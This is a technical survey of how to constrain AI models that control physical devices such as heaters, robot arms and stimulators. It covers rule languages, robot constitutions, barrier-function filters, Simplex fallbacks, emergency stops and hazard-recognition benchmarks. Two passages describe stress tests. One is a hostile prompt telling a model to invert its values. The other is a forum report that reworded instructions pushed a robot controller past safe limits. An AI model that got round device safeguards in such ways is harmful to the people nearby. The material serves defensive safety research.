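"Always" requires every reading to pass, so its score is the smallest margin, 0.03 m/s. If the third reading had been 0.52 m/s, the score would have been −0.03 m/s. "Eventually" requires only one reading to pass, so its score is the largest margin. For the rule "the arm eventually slows below 0.30 m/s", the fifth reading has the largest margin, so the score is 0.05 m/s. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives general formulas for both scores, using the same minimum and maximum.

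The positive score doesn't prove that the arm was always slow enough. If the arm can speed up and slow down at 2 m/s², it could have reached about 0.54 m/s between the second and third readings. Requiring every reading to have a margin of at least 0.1 m/s would rule that out. Scores in different units also need a common scale, because a margin of 0.03 m/s can't be compared directly with one of 2 °C.

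Tools such as *RTAMT* (2020) compute the score while a system runs, which gives a controller time to react as the margin shrinks. Control barrier functions use a similar margin to restrict each movement before the arm reaches its limit. A monitor can't determine at 10:00 whether the heater's power will go off by 10:10, so it is more practical to check whether the heater has been on in an empty room for the past 600 seconds.

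### Rule languages for AI agents

Few programmers write temporal logic, so some researchers have built small languages for limiting what an AI agent does. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a list of conditions to check and an enforcement. A heater rule in this form could look like this:

```
rule @heater_in_empty_room
trigger
  state_change
check
  heater_on
  room_empty_for(600)
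enforce
  invoke_action(heater_off)
end
```

The trigger determines when the program checks the rule. If every condition under "check" is true, the program enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, taking a predefined action or having the model reconsider. For this rule, asking the user would be useless because nobody is in the room.

A programmer still has to write the code behind `room_empty_for`. The trigger also needs care, because AgentSpec checks its rules at certain points in the agent's work, and an empty room may produce no events. The heater could then run all night without AgentSpec checking the rule, unless a clock tick also counts as a change of state.

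Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. One of their rules stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of danger. With 12 handwritten rules for 250 dangerous cases, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking the conditions took about a millisecond. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the benchmark, so the perfect result is weak evidence about dangers that the benchmark leaves out.

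Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules from ten safety guidelines and some examples. They report that 95.6 percent of the actions the rules blocked were dangerous (precision) and that the rules blocked 71.0 percent of dangerous actions (recall). Elsewhere they say the rules blocked 95.6 percent of dangerous cases, which doesn't match the recall figure. One rule wrongly allowed a kettle full of wine to go on a burner. Another, based on a vague guideline about pouring, banned all pouring, including watering plants. A person should therefore review generated rules and test them on safe tasks as well as dangerous ones.

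### Rules that the model applies itself

A designer can also write rules in plain language and leave their interpretation to a model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, did this at Google DeepMind. Their "constitution" is a list of rules placed at the start of a model's prompt, and the model judges whether an instruction violates it. They generated the rules in four steps:

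1. A vision-language model looked at an ordinary photograph of a home or office and suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table. An image generator made the change.
2. The first model described possible situations, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
3. A merging step went through the rules and kept each new one only if the list didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.
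4. An amending step asked a model to invent a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, then to revise the rule to handle that case. The researchers repeated this up to ten times.

Researchers measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. They also ran the test with a hostile prompt, instructing the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

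| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement | Agreement, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the longest constitution added only about four percentage points, and the 32 unamended rules did worse than no rules. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so the best result is probably partly luck. The large gains under the hostile prompt are partly an effect of the test, because a model without a constitution had only the reversed values to follow. Still, the results suggest that specific rules work better than general ones when something has corrupted the model's own judgement.

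These scores measure answers to questions, not a robot's movements. In a live video test, the model correctly flagged using a knife on a person's hand, but it also flagged cutting a banana, which it classed as a fragile item.

Engineers can also derive a constitution from STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this for an AI tool that helps with safety analysis, and ties each of the constitution's 29 principles to a point in the code that enforces it. An assistant that controls a heater could use the same arrangement. The constitution would give the model the reason for the heater's limit, and the code would enforce the limit even if the model made a mistake.

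### Comparing the three forms

| | Temporal logic | AgentSpec | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact about times and quantities | Exact once a programmer has defined each condition | Depends on how the model reads the words |
| Unforeseen cases | Covers only what its terms describe | The same, though a list of permitted items also stops unlisted ones | Can cover objects nobody listed, but may misjudge them |
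| Readers | Specialists, who still make mistakes | Programmers, and perhaps owners if the rule is short | Anyone, if it is short |

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with narrow scope. Prompts are also poorly suited to rules about timing, but exact rules multiply quickly because safety can depend on which objects are used together. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating food in a microwave, which is safe in a ceramic bowl and dangerous in a metal one. A home with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs, too many to write a rule for each.

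There is poor evidence that people can easily check formal rules, though researchers often promote them as easy to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a capture-the-flag game and asked whether a set of rules would always keep a team safe and let it win. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worst on those that could lead to a loss. Participants familiar with formal methods did better but also tended to be overconfident. Translating the symbols into English made no clear difference.

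A document in plain language can still be too long to be useful. The highest-scoring constitution has 298,000 characters and would take over three hours to read. It may be better to show owners examples of what a rule does, such as "You leave at 10:00 and the heater goes off at 10:10", and to include cases where the rule fails.

Exact rules and a constitution work best together. A few dangers, such as fire, burns and excessive force, are severe and easy to name, so exact rules should cover them. A constitution can cover the rest, as long as it can't override an exact rule.

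### When the sensor is wrong

An exact rule can have a high robustness score while a child is in danger. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to write constraints about the true situation, such as "while a child is within reach", rather than about the controller's model of it. But a program can check only sensor output. If a motion sensor reports an empty room because the child in it is asleep, every rule that depends on "child present" will give the wrong result.

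Better detection narrows the gap. The model that Lu and colleagues trained first marks the objects it will handle and any nearby objects that matter, then assesses the danger. This improved risk identification by about 31 and 42 percent over two base models and reduced false alarms. Some errors will remain, so the rule has to allow for them.

One way is to replace "child present" with a probability. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a burn to a child is 50 times as bad as switching the heater off needlessly. By the earlier threshold formula, the heater should go off when the probability that a child is within reach exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. This works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate, and the accuracy of small probabilities is hard to establish. If a tester found children in 20 of 1,000 independent cases that the detector rated at 2 percent, the true rate could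 still be from about 1.2 to 3.1 percent.

Another way is to treat "unknown" as dangerous. Doshi and colleagues propose that software label information "yes", "no" or "unsure", and ask for confirmation when the label is "unsure". AgentSpec's list of things that may get wet has a similar effect. The designer still has to decide which answer is dangerous. To prevent a fire, the assistant should treat a silent room as empty, but to prevent harm from cold it should treat the room as occupied.

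Neither method helps when the detector gives a wrong answer with high confidence, such as when a camera classifies a child under a blanket as an empty bed. To prevent the worst injuries, designers should therefore look for a rule that doesn't depend on the uncertain term. A plug that cuts the power an hour after the last button press limits the danger regardless of who is in the room, and a guard over the heating element protects a child even if no sensor has detected them.

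### When two rules conflict

The AR policies in Arya avoid conflicts because each can only make content less intrusive. Heater rules can't avoid conflicts this way because both "on" and "off" can injure someone, so designers have to rank the rules.

Suppose a frail woman is asleep in a bedroom at 15 °C. She has asked for the portable heater to stay on all night, but the motion sensor has detected nothing for ten minutes. The rules, in order of rank, are:

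1. Switch the portable heater off after 600 seconds without confirmed presence.
2. Keep the room at 18 °C unless it is known to be empty.
3. Do what the resident asked.

| Possible action | Fire rule | Cold rule | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heater on | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Switch it off and do nothing else | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Switch it off and turn up the central heating | Kept | Kept | Broken |

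Under a strict ranking, the program first discards every action that breaks the fire rule. Of the two that remain, it discards the one that breaks the cold rule, so only the central heating is left. Her request would affect the choice only if more than one action were left.

If the system added up weighted scores instead, a strong enough request could outweigh the fire rule, or the system could get stuck between two rules. Sermanet and colleagues recall Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot must fetch fuel from a dangerous place. Its laws rank obedience above self-preservation, but the robot weighs one against the other and runs in circles around the fuel.

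Strict ranking works only if the highest rule can be satisfied by staying within a set limit. If the fire rule were "make the risk of fire as small as possible", the heater could never run, because even a well-placed heater carries some risk, and the cold rule would never have any effect. The program also needs enough actions to choose from. If the central heating is broken and the program can only turn the heater on or off, it will turn it off and leave the woman in the cold. Its options should therefore include waking her or calling a carer.

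## Enforcing the constraints while the system runs

A written rule protects people only if some part of the device can overrule the AI model. A device can have several such parts, or layers, and the slower ones usually have more information about the situation.

### Layers from slow to fast

| Layer | Typical reaction time | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Under half a second for a small model inside the device, 20 seconds or more for a long plan | The request, the camera picture and the likely purpose | Anything that changes after it answers |
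| Safety filter, which checks each proposed action | 10 to 100 milliseconds (ms), mostly spent waiting for sensors | The exact command and the measured distance to a hand | The purpose, and anyone the sensors miss |
| Motor or stimulator controller | About 1 ms | Force, speed, position or current | Who is touching the device, and why |
| Physical protection | Almost none for a slipping clutch, seconds to minutes for a thermal cut-out | Its own load or temperature | Everything else |

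A thermal cut-out reacts slowly because the heat has to reach it. This delay is acceptable in an oven, which also heats up slowly, but in a heated glove the cut-out has to sit close to the skin.

An accident in 2022 shows why one layer is not enough. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* reports that a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger by making its move before the child's hand was out of the way. The move itself would have passed a check. A filter that measured the distance to the hand could have held the robot back, and a force limit in the motor could have reduced the injury even if the camera had missed the hand.

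A request that looks safe can also lead to unsafe movement. In the forum thread *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a developer reports that rewording an instruction pushed a robot's controller outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 matched pairs, though the instruction never looked unsafe. A forum post is weak evidence, but the problem is a good reason to check the final command as well as the request.

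Layers add little protection if they share a weakness. If two layers depend on the same camera, a coat hung over it disables both. At least one layer should therefore use a different sensor, or no sensor at all.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the device is from breaking a constraint. Engineers write it as *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the device and its surroundings, such as the positions of a robot arm and a hand. The constraint holds as long as *h*(*x*) is zero or more.

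A filter that acted only when *h* reached zero would let the device arrive there at full speed. The filter instead requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. If an error has already made *h* negative, the condition forces it to rise again. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the proof that a device which starts with *h* at or above zero and always meets the condition will stay there.

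Take a device that is 0.5 m from a still hand and must stay at least 0.2 m away. The margin is *h* = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m. If the device approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. With *α* = 2 per second, the condition becomes

−*v* ≥ −2 × 0.3, and so *v* ≤ 0.6 m/s.

At a distance of 0.3 m, the limit has fallen to 0.2 m/s. A device that always moves at the limit halves its remaining margin about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches the 0.2 m boundary.

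The filter compares this limit with the command from the AI model and picks the nearest permitted action. A command of 0.4 m/s passes unchanged, and a command of 1 m/s becomes 0.6 m/s. In two or three dimensions, the filter limits only the speed towards the hand. If the command is 0.8 m/s towards the hand and 0.6 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

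The value of *α* has to suit the device's brakes. A device that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at *α*²*h*, which is 1.2 m/s² in the example. With *α* = 10, the filter would permit 3 m/s at the same distance, and the device would have to brake at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. Few home devices could brake that hard, so most could not stop in time from the speeds the filter allowed.

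The filter also has to run often enough, because the device usually keeps following its last command between checks. At 0.6 m/s, it moves 6 cm between checks if they run every 100 ms, but with only one check per second it would move 0.6 m and hit the hand. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses this kind of filter for robots that approach a group of people. The filter holds each command until the next check, and the paper describes the result as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

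### A moving hand and a late command

If the hand moves towards the device at speed *w*, the margin shrinks at *v* + *w*, and the limit becomes

*v* ≤ *αh* − *w*.

With the same 0.3 m margin, a hand approaching at 0.6 m/s reduces the device's speed limit to zero, so the device must stop. If the hand approaches at 1 m/s, the limit is −0.4 m/s, so the device must retreat at 0.4 m/s or more.

Delay lowers the limit further. With a delay of 100 ms, a command sent now takes effect 0.1 seconds later, and nothing can change the movement in between. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, therefore apply the condition to the predicted state at the moment the command will take effect. If the device is already moving at speed *v*<sub>0</sub> and the delay is *τ*, the limit is

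*v* ≤ *α*[*h* − *τ*(*v*<sub>0</sub> + *w*)] − *w*.

The table uses *v*<sub>0</sub> = 0.6 m/s and assumes that the hand keeps a steady speed. Negative numbers mean that the device must retreat.

| Speed of the hand towards the device | Limit without delay | Limit with 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.6 m/s | 0 m/s | −0.24 m/s |
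| 1 m/s | −0.4 m/s | −0.72 m/s |

With the delay, the device has to stop when the hand moves at 0.4 m/s rather than 0.6 m/s. A quick reach can be much faster. At 2 m/s, the device would have to back away at about 1.9 m/s, which a wall behind it may prevent. In that case no permitted action exists, and the filter cannot keep the distance. Ames and colleagues' proof applies only if the device can always carry out a permitted command, so limits on contact force are still needed for cases in which it can't.

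The filter also needs to allow for measurement errors. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, an automated car followed another car whose position and speed it measured with some error. The basic filter let the automated car get too close, but a filter that assumed the worst error within known bounds kept it at a safe distance. In the hand example without delay, possible errors of 2 cm in the distance and 0.1 m/s in the hand's speed would lower the limit by 0.14 m/s.

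### Handing control to a simpler program

A safety filter adjusts individual commands. A Simplex architecture instead replaces the whole controller when it becomes unsafe. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on the method, traces this version of the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The arrangement has three parts:

- a complex controller, such as a neural network, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe;
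- a simple controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. If a language model that runs a home's heating fails, a thermostat that holds 18 °C is an adequate replacement, although it can't answer questions or plan around the family's holiday.

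The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. Engineers call the states where this is possible the recoverable region. Suppose a robot arm moves at up to 1 m/s, and its simple controller brakes at 2 m/s². Braking from full speed takes 0.25 m. If the monitor checks every 100 ms, the arm can travel another 0.1 m before the monitor reacts, so the monitor has to be set to switch at least 0.35 m before the boundary. For more complicated machines, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the recoverable region with mathematical proofs closely related to barrier functions, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*.

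Distance alone is not always enough to decide when to switch to the simple controller. An exoskeleton can safely lock its knees when the wearer has both feet on the floor, but locking them mid-step could make the wearer fall. The simple controller may have to finish the step before locking the knees, so the monitor has to switch early enough to allow for that.

The monitor needs a wider margin before it returns control to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as the arm was 0.36 m from the boundary, control could switch back and forth many times a second and shake the arm. Requiring 0.5 m would prevent most of this switching. For a device attached to someone's body, a cautious default is to wait for the wearer to approve the return.

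Running a second copy of the same AI model does not provide this protection, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes this weakness of duplicated software and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. Perception needs protection because even a verified braking program will not stop for a person whom the system's only camera fails to detect.

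### A distance that grows as information ages

Filters need current information, but a vision-language model (VLM) takes time to examine a picture. Its latest answer may still be "box" after a hand has replaced the box. AEGIS, a robot-arm safety layer presented in August 2026, accounts for this delay by setting the arm's stand-off distance according to the VLM's last answer and how old that answer is.

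AEGIS keeps a number *p* between 0 and 1 for its belief that the object in the way is a person. Each answer from the VLM moves *p* up or down. Between answers, *p* drifts back towards a cautious starting value *p*<sub>0</sub>:

*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> + (*p*<sub>last</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)e<sup>−*λt*</sup>,

where *p*<sub>last</sub> is the value just after the last answer, *t* is the time since then and *λ* sets how fast the answer loses its influence. A higher *p* means a larger distance, and above a certain value the arm stops.

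In an example with invented figures, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.6, *p* moves halfway to *p*<sub>0</sub> every second, and an object that is certain to be a person (*p* = 1) requires 10 cm of extra distance. Just after the answer "box", *p* is 0.1 and the extra distance is 1 cm. One second later, *p* is 0.35 and the distance is 3.5 cm. If the arm stops when *p* exceeds 0.45, it will stop about 1.7 seconds after the last answer unless a new one arrives.

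The developers compared AEGIS with two simpler rules, one that always treated the obstacle as a person and one that used the latest answer however old it was. In the simplest simulation, with 250 random runs of each scenario, the first rule never got the arm past a stationary box. The second got the arm past the box but sometimes moved it into a hand that reached in quickly. AEGIS delivered the object past the box every time and never hit a hand.

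Part of that advantage came from a fixed extra distance that only AEGIS had. When none of the rules had it, AEGIS was still significantly safer than trusting the latest answer, but the difference disappeared when all of them had it. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a few centimetres of distance, without tracking the age of anything.

The tests on a real arm, a small Niryo NED3 Pro, used a box as the obstacle and shorter distances because the workspace was cramped.

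| Rule | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Always assume a person | Never moved while the box was there |
| Trust the latest answer | Delivered in all six runs, but in one the gripper ended up inside the detected outline of the box |
| AEGIS | Delivered in two of three runs and stayed outside the outline in all three; in the other run it stopped because the box was too close to the destination |

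Three runs are too few to show that AEGIS avoids such errors. The one intrusion also followed a brief failure to detect the box, and similar failures occurred in the AEGIS runs. In a separate test, the arm went around a box but stopped whenever the VLM detected a hand, then continued once the hand was gone.

Some of the prototype's defaults were unsafe. If the VLM gave an unreadable reply, the software counted it as "no hands" instead of "unknown". It measured an answer's age from when the answer arrived, although the picture was already older by then. The distance applied only to the gripper, and in simulation the robot's forearm sometimes crossed the protected area.

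### Limits on a whole interaction

A filter that examines one command at a time will miss harm that builds up over a session of individually acceptable actions. A glove at 48 °C is safe for a minute but burns the wearer after ten. A muscle stimulator might give hundreds of permitted contractions and leave the wearer too tired to grip a stair rail.

Ramnauth and colleagues designed their Grounded Observer for this kind of gradual failure, though in conversation. One AI model proposes a reply, and a separate observer checks it against a set of rules and a record of the interaction so far. Each rule has a tolerance, so the observer can accept a reply that deviates slightly and give the model a hint for the next turn. If the deviation is too large, the model has to try again. After a limited number of attempts, the system can use a reply or action that the designers prepared.

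In one example, a user's frustration is high, and the rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05, a reply that scores 0.47 passes and one that scores 0.21 fails. For a heated glove, the score could be the heat dose so far, and the tolerance should be zero.

Ramnauth and colleagues describe three uses of the framework: casual conversation, a robot that helped autistic adults practise small talk at home, and a robot that helped upset children calm down at school. The home robot's most important safe behaviour was often to do nothing. It skipped a session if its sensors detected several people and a conversation. A haptic or muscle-stimulation device could also be blocked from starting while its user is cooking or carrying a child, so that no later check is needed to stop a dangerous movement.

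The school robot had an observer for each activity and a higher-level observer that could end an activity or switch to another. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child, which an ordinary assistant would avoid. A device that guides someone's arm must also be allowed to stop a task the user wants to finish.

These uses show that the arrangement can run for weeks outside a laboratory, but they provide little evidence about injuries. Ramnauth and colleagues did not intend them to prove that the observer works better than other methods, and they acknowledge that it can enforce only what its sensors and scores capture. An observer that underestimates a heat dose allows a burn, which is more serious than the awkward reply it produces when it misjudges frustration. Physical totals such as heat, force and time should therefore come from direct measurements and a fixed program.

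### A stop that works without the model

A person may notice a danger that every automatic layer has missed, so they need a way to stop the device themselves. The stop function has to work even when the network is down or the model has crashed, so it needs its own path to the motor, heater or stimulator.

A motor controller must accept a stop command at any point in a movement, without finishing the movement first. The AEGIS arm could not stop until it had finished the command in progress. That wait was roughly 10,000 times as long as the calculation that checked a command against the arm's geometric limits, so speeding up the calculation would hardly have made the arm stop sooner.

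People need more than one way to trigger a stop. A small speech recogniser inside the device can listen for a few fixed words, but saying and recognising "stop" takes about a second, during which a device moving at 0.6 m/s travels 0.6 m. It is often faster to pull away, press a large button or release a switch that the user has to hold down while the device runs. The device must not be able to prevent the movement, so a person whose right hand is under stimulation needs a switch for the left hand or a foot. Someone who can move neither could use a head or breath switch, and someone who can't speak can still use the physical control.

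A crashed computer cannot send a stop command, so engineers have the computer send a regular "still working" signal to a separate timer, called a watchdog. If the signal should come every 50 ms, the timer can trigger the safe state after three misses, or 150 ms. Ramnauth and colleagues used watchdog programs on their home robot to detect camera and microphone failures as well.

The stop should put the device in its chosen safe state, which is not always "off". A muscle stimulator needs two controls, one that gradually reduces the current and one that cuts it immediately if it is causing pain. If several devices are running and it isn't clear which one the user means, the assistant should stop every device that can be stopped safely, starting with the most dangerous.

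A stopped device should stay stopped until a person restarts it, and the AI model should have no way to cancel the stop. A voice on the television will sometimes trigger a stop by accident. This is acceptable where stopping is harmless, but a device that supports someone's weight should require a clearer signal before it stops.

### False alarms and devices that get stuck

Filters can block useful movements as well as dangerous ones. The developer in the forum thread reports that their safety check fires in about 4 percent of harmless episodes. Someone who used such a device 25 times a day would be interrupted needlessly about once a day, and might switch the check off as a result. The developer argues that anyone who sells such a filter should publish this rate.

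How much safety constraints reduce task performance varies widely. Always assuming a person made the AEGIS arm useless near a box, while AgentSpec's rules lowered a simulated household robot's success rate on safe tasks by only about four percentage points. A filter can also improve task success, since a collision often ruins the task. *VLSA* (Hu et al., 2025) added a barrier-function filter to robot control models and reported 59 percent better obstacle avoidance and a 17 percent rise in task success. Its benchmark deliberately put obstacles in the robot's way, so the gain would probably be smaller in a clear room.

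Deadlock is a harder problem. If a cup is directly behind a resting hand and the model commands the arm to move straight ahead, the filter removes the forward movement as the arm gets close. The command contains no sideways movement, so the arm stands still. A slight push to one side may not free it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that such filters can create stuck points to which the device returns after a small disturbance, even with a single obstacle of simple shape. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) adds that a filtered system can circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

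One remedy is to plan a way around the obstacle before the filter has to intervene. In AEGIS, the arm swung between advancing and retreating for 40 commands because it chose a new route after every step. The swinging stopped when the developers made it keep to one route unless the obstacle moved more than 3 cm. Another remedy is to train the controller together with its filter. In a test with one round obstacle, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) found that this removed the stable point where the device could get stuck, and the device reached its goal from every starting position tested.

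Some deadlocks will remain, because sometimes there is no safe way past the person. An arm with an empty gripper can wait and ask the person to move, but an arm holding a pan of boiling water needs somewhere to put it down, so it should check for a place before it picks up the pan.

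## Testing whether AI models recognise physical danger

A safety filter can keep a robot arm away from a hand by measuring the distance between them. Distance measurements can't reveal other dangers, such as a toddler with an adult's pill in his mouth. To help in that case, an AI system's model must recognise the pill and the harm it could do to a small child. Researchers test this ability with written questions, pictures, videos and simulated robots, and the same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

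### Test cases from hospital records

The pill comes from a real hospital report. About 100 US hospitals send short descriptions of the injuries they treat to the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects about 500,000 cases a year. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used the 2023 records to build ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the test that Google DeepMind used for its robot constitutions. One AI model turned the reports into scenarios, and another criticised the drafts until they were clear and close to the original. The test has three parts:

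- **Text.** Each of 319 scenarios comes with a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother that the child has one of her pills. The model picks the likeliest injury and its severity from four options each, then judges how the action would change them.
- **Video.** Of 287 generated clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 are harmless but potentially confusing. The model judges whether someone could get hurt, and gives the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.
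- **Images.** Each of 164 generated pictures comes with a physical limit, such as a maximum of 10 kg per arm. The model points to the objects that the robot may handle, and pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation.

Five human raters labelled each scenario and video to set the correct answers, and the researchers discarded cases on which the raters disagreed too much. They kept a video only if at least 60 percent of raters agreed and their timestamps had a standard deviation below one second. For images, at least 80 percent of raters had to agree that a forbidden object was present. This filtering makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous cases, where a device most needs a safe default.

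### Scores in late 2025

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from text with an average accuracy of 92.3 percent. They were worse at judging actions, with a top score of 74 percent for the effect of an action and 66 percent for the severity of the injury that could still follow. Judging actions matters more than identifying injuries for a device that controls an oven or a muscle, because the device has to choose what to do.

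The models found danger even harder to recognise in video than in text. The accuracy gap was 40 percent for GPT-5 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, but much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also gave the best estimates of the last useful moment, which were off by 0.75 seconds on average and within half a second in 56 percent of the videos.

Those timing figures are less reassuring than they look. The half-second window extends in both directions, so it includes some answers that come too late. A pan falls 1.2 metres in half a second. The model also answers after seeing the whole clip, whereas a camera in a kitchen has no footage of what happens next. Glasses must give a warning earlier than a robot must act, because the wearer needs time to hear it and react.

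The models did worst on physical limits, violating the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 percent of the images, depending on the model. Most often, they misjudged what the robot's gripper could hold. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 similar examples to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. It violated fewer limits than any of the others, and its written reasoning was half as long. However, the measure does not penalise excessive caution, since a model that pointed to nothing would have no violations.

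### Small models for devices that must react quickly

Camera glasses need a model that runs all the time, answers quickly and works without a network. Only a small model fits inside such a device, and small models tend to recognise less. GPT-5 mini was 20 percent less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the most likely injury and 19 percent less accurate at recognising severe injuries. GPT-5 nano, which is even smaller, was only 5 percent less accurate than GPT-5 on the first task and 17 percent less accurate on the second, so size alone does not explain the drop in accuracy.

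In the *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests that follow a situation over time, smaller Qwen3.5 models had higher harm rates, rising from 5.1 percent with 35 billion parameters to 13.9 percent with 4 billion and 78.5 percent with 2 billion. *EMBGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained specifically to detect hazards in the home. Their accuracy in identifying the hazard was 6.6 percent with 2 billion parameters and 23.4 percent with 4 billion, which is still low. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a risk rate of 9 percent, compared with 69 percent for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but these models come from different companies, so their training may explain much of the difference.

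Jindal and colleagues found that all the models broke fewer physical limits when they reasoned before answering, and that the small ones improved most. But reasoning takes time, and the user may have very little. In *WAtcher* (2026), a study of robot arms, large models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per request when given all the available inputs. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 29 metres in 21 seconds.

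That study also tested a small monitor trained for the robot's own tasks, which added about 32 milliseconds to each decision. The monitor detected 36 of 57 hazards and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the safe moments, while GPT-6 Astra detected 43 hazards but wrongly flagged 27 percent. A small, task-specific monitor is therefore a sensible choice for known dangers that develop quickly, and a large model can check for unusual ones when there is time.

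### Google's robotics models in 2026

In April, Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that, on Google's own tests, its robotics models were 6 percent better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks in text and 10 percent better in video. Both gains are relative to another 2025 model, so they don't show how much of the gap between text and video remains.

The next version came out in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model can stop a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. It also reports that the model finds key moments in a video with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. The 0.96 seconds is for moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, so it can't be compared with the 0.75 seconds for injuries.

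Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A manufacturer that made the model the only safeguard on a child's heated glove would breach that condition.

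### False alarms and missed dangers

A model that called everything dangerous would never miss a hazard, and nobody could use it. A useful test therefore needs safe cases too, and two separate rates:

false-alarm rate = safe cases flagged ÷ all safe cases

missed-danger rate = dangerous cases not flagged ÷ all dangerous cases

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a particular action is safe in a household scene described in text, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot or cold. Half of the 1,000 cases are safe.

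| Model | Safe actions flagged, out of 500 | False-alarm rate | Dangerous actions missed, out of 500 | Missed-danger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 16.0% | 13 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107 | 21.4% | 18 | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 6.6% | 41 | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 10.4% | 108 | 21.6% |

Qwen3-32B made the fewest errors in total, but GPT-5 mini missed less than a third as many dangers. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, as in the threshold formula for the stove. Gemini 3 Pro, which is not in the table, missed 0.8 percent of dangers but flagged 22.7 percent of safe actions.

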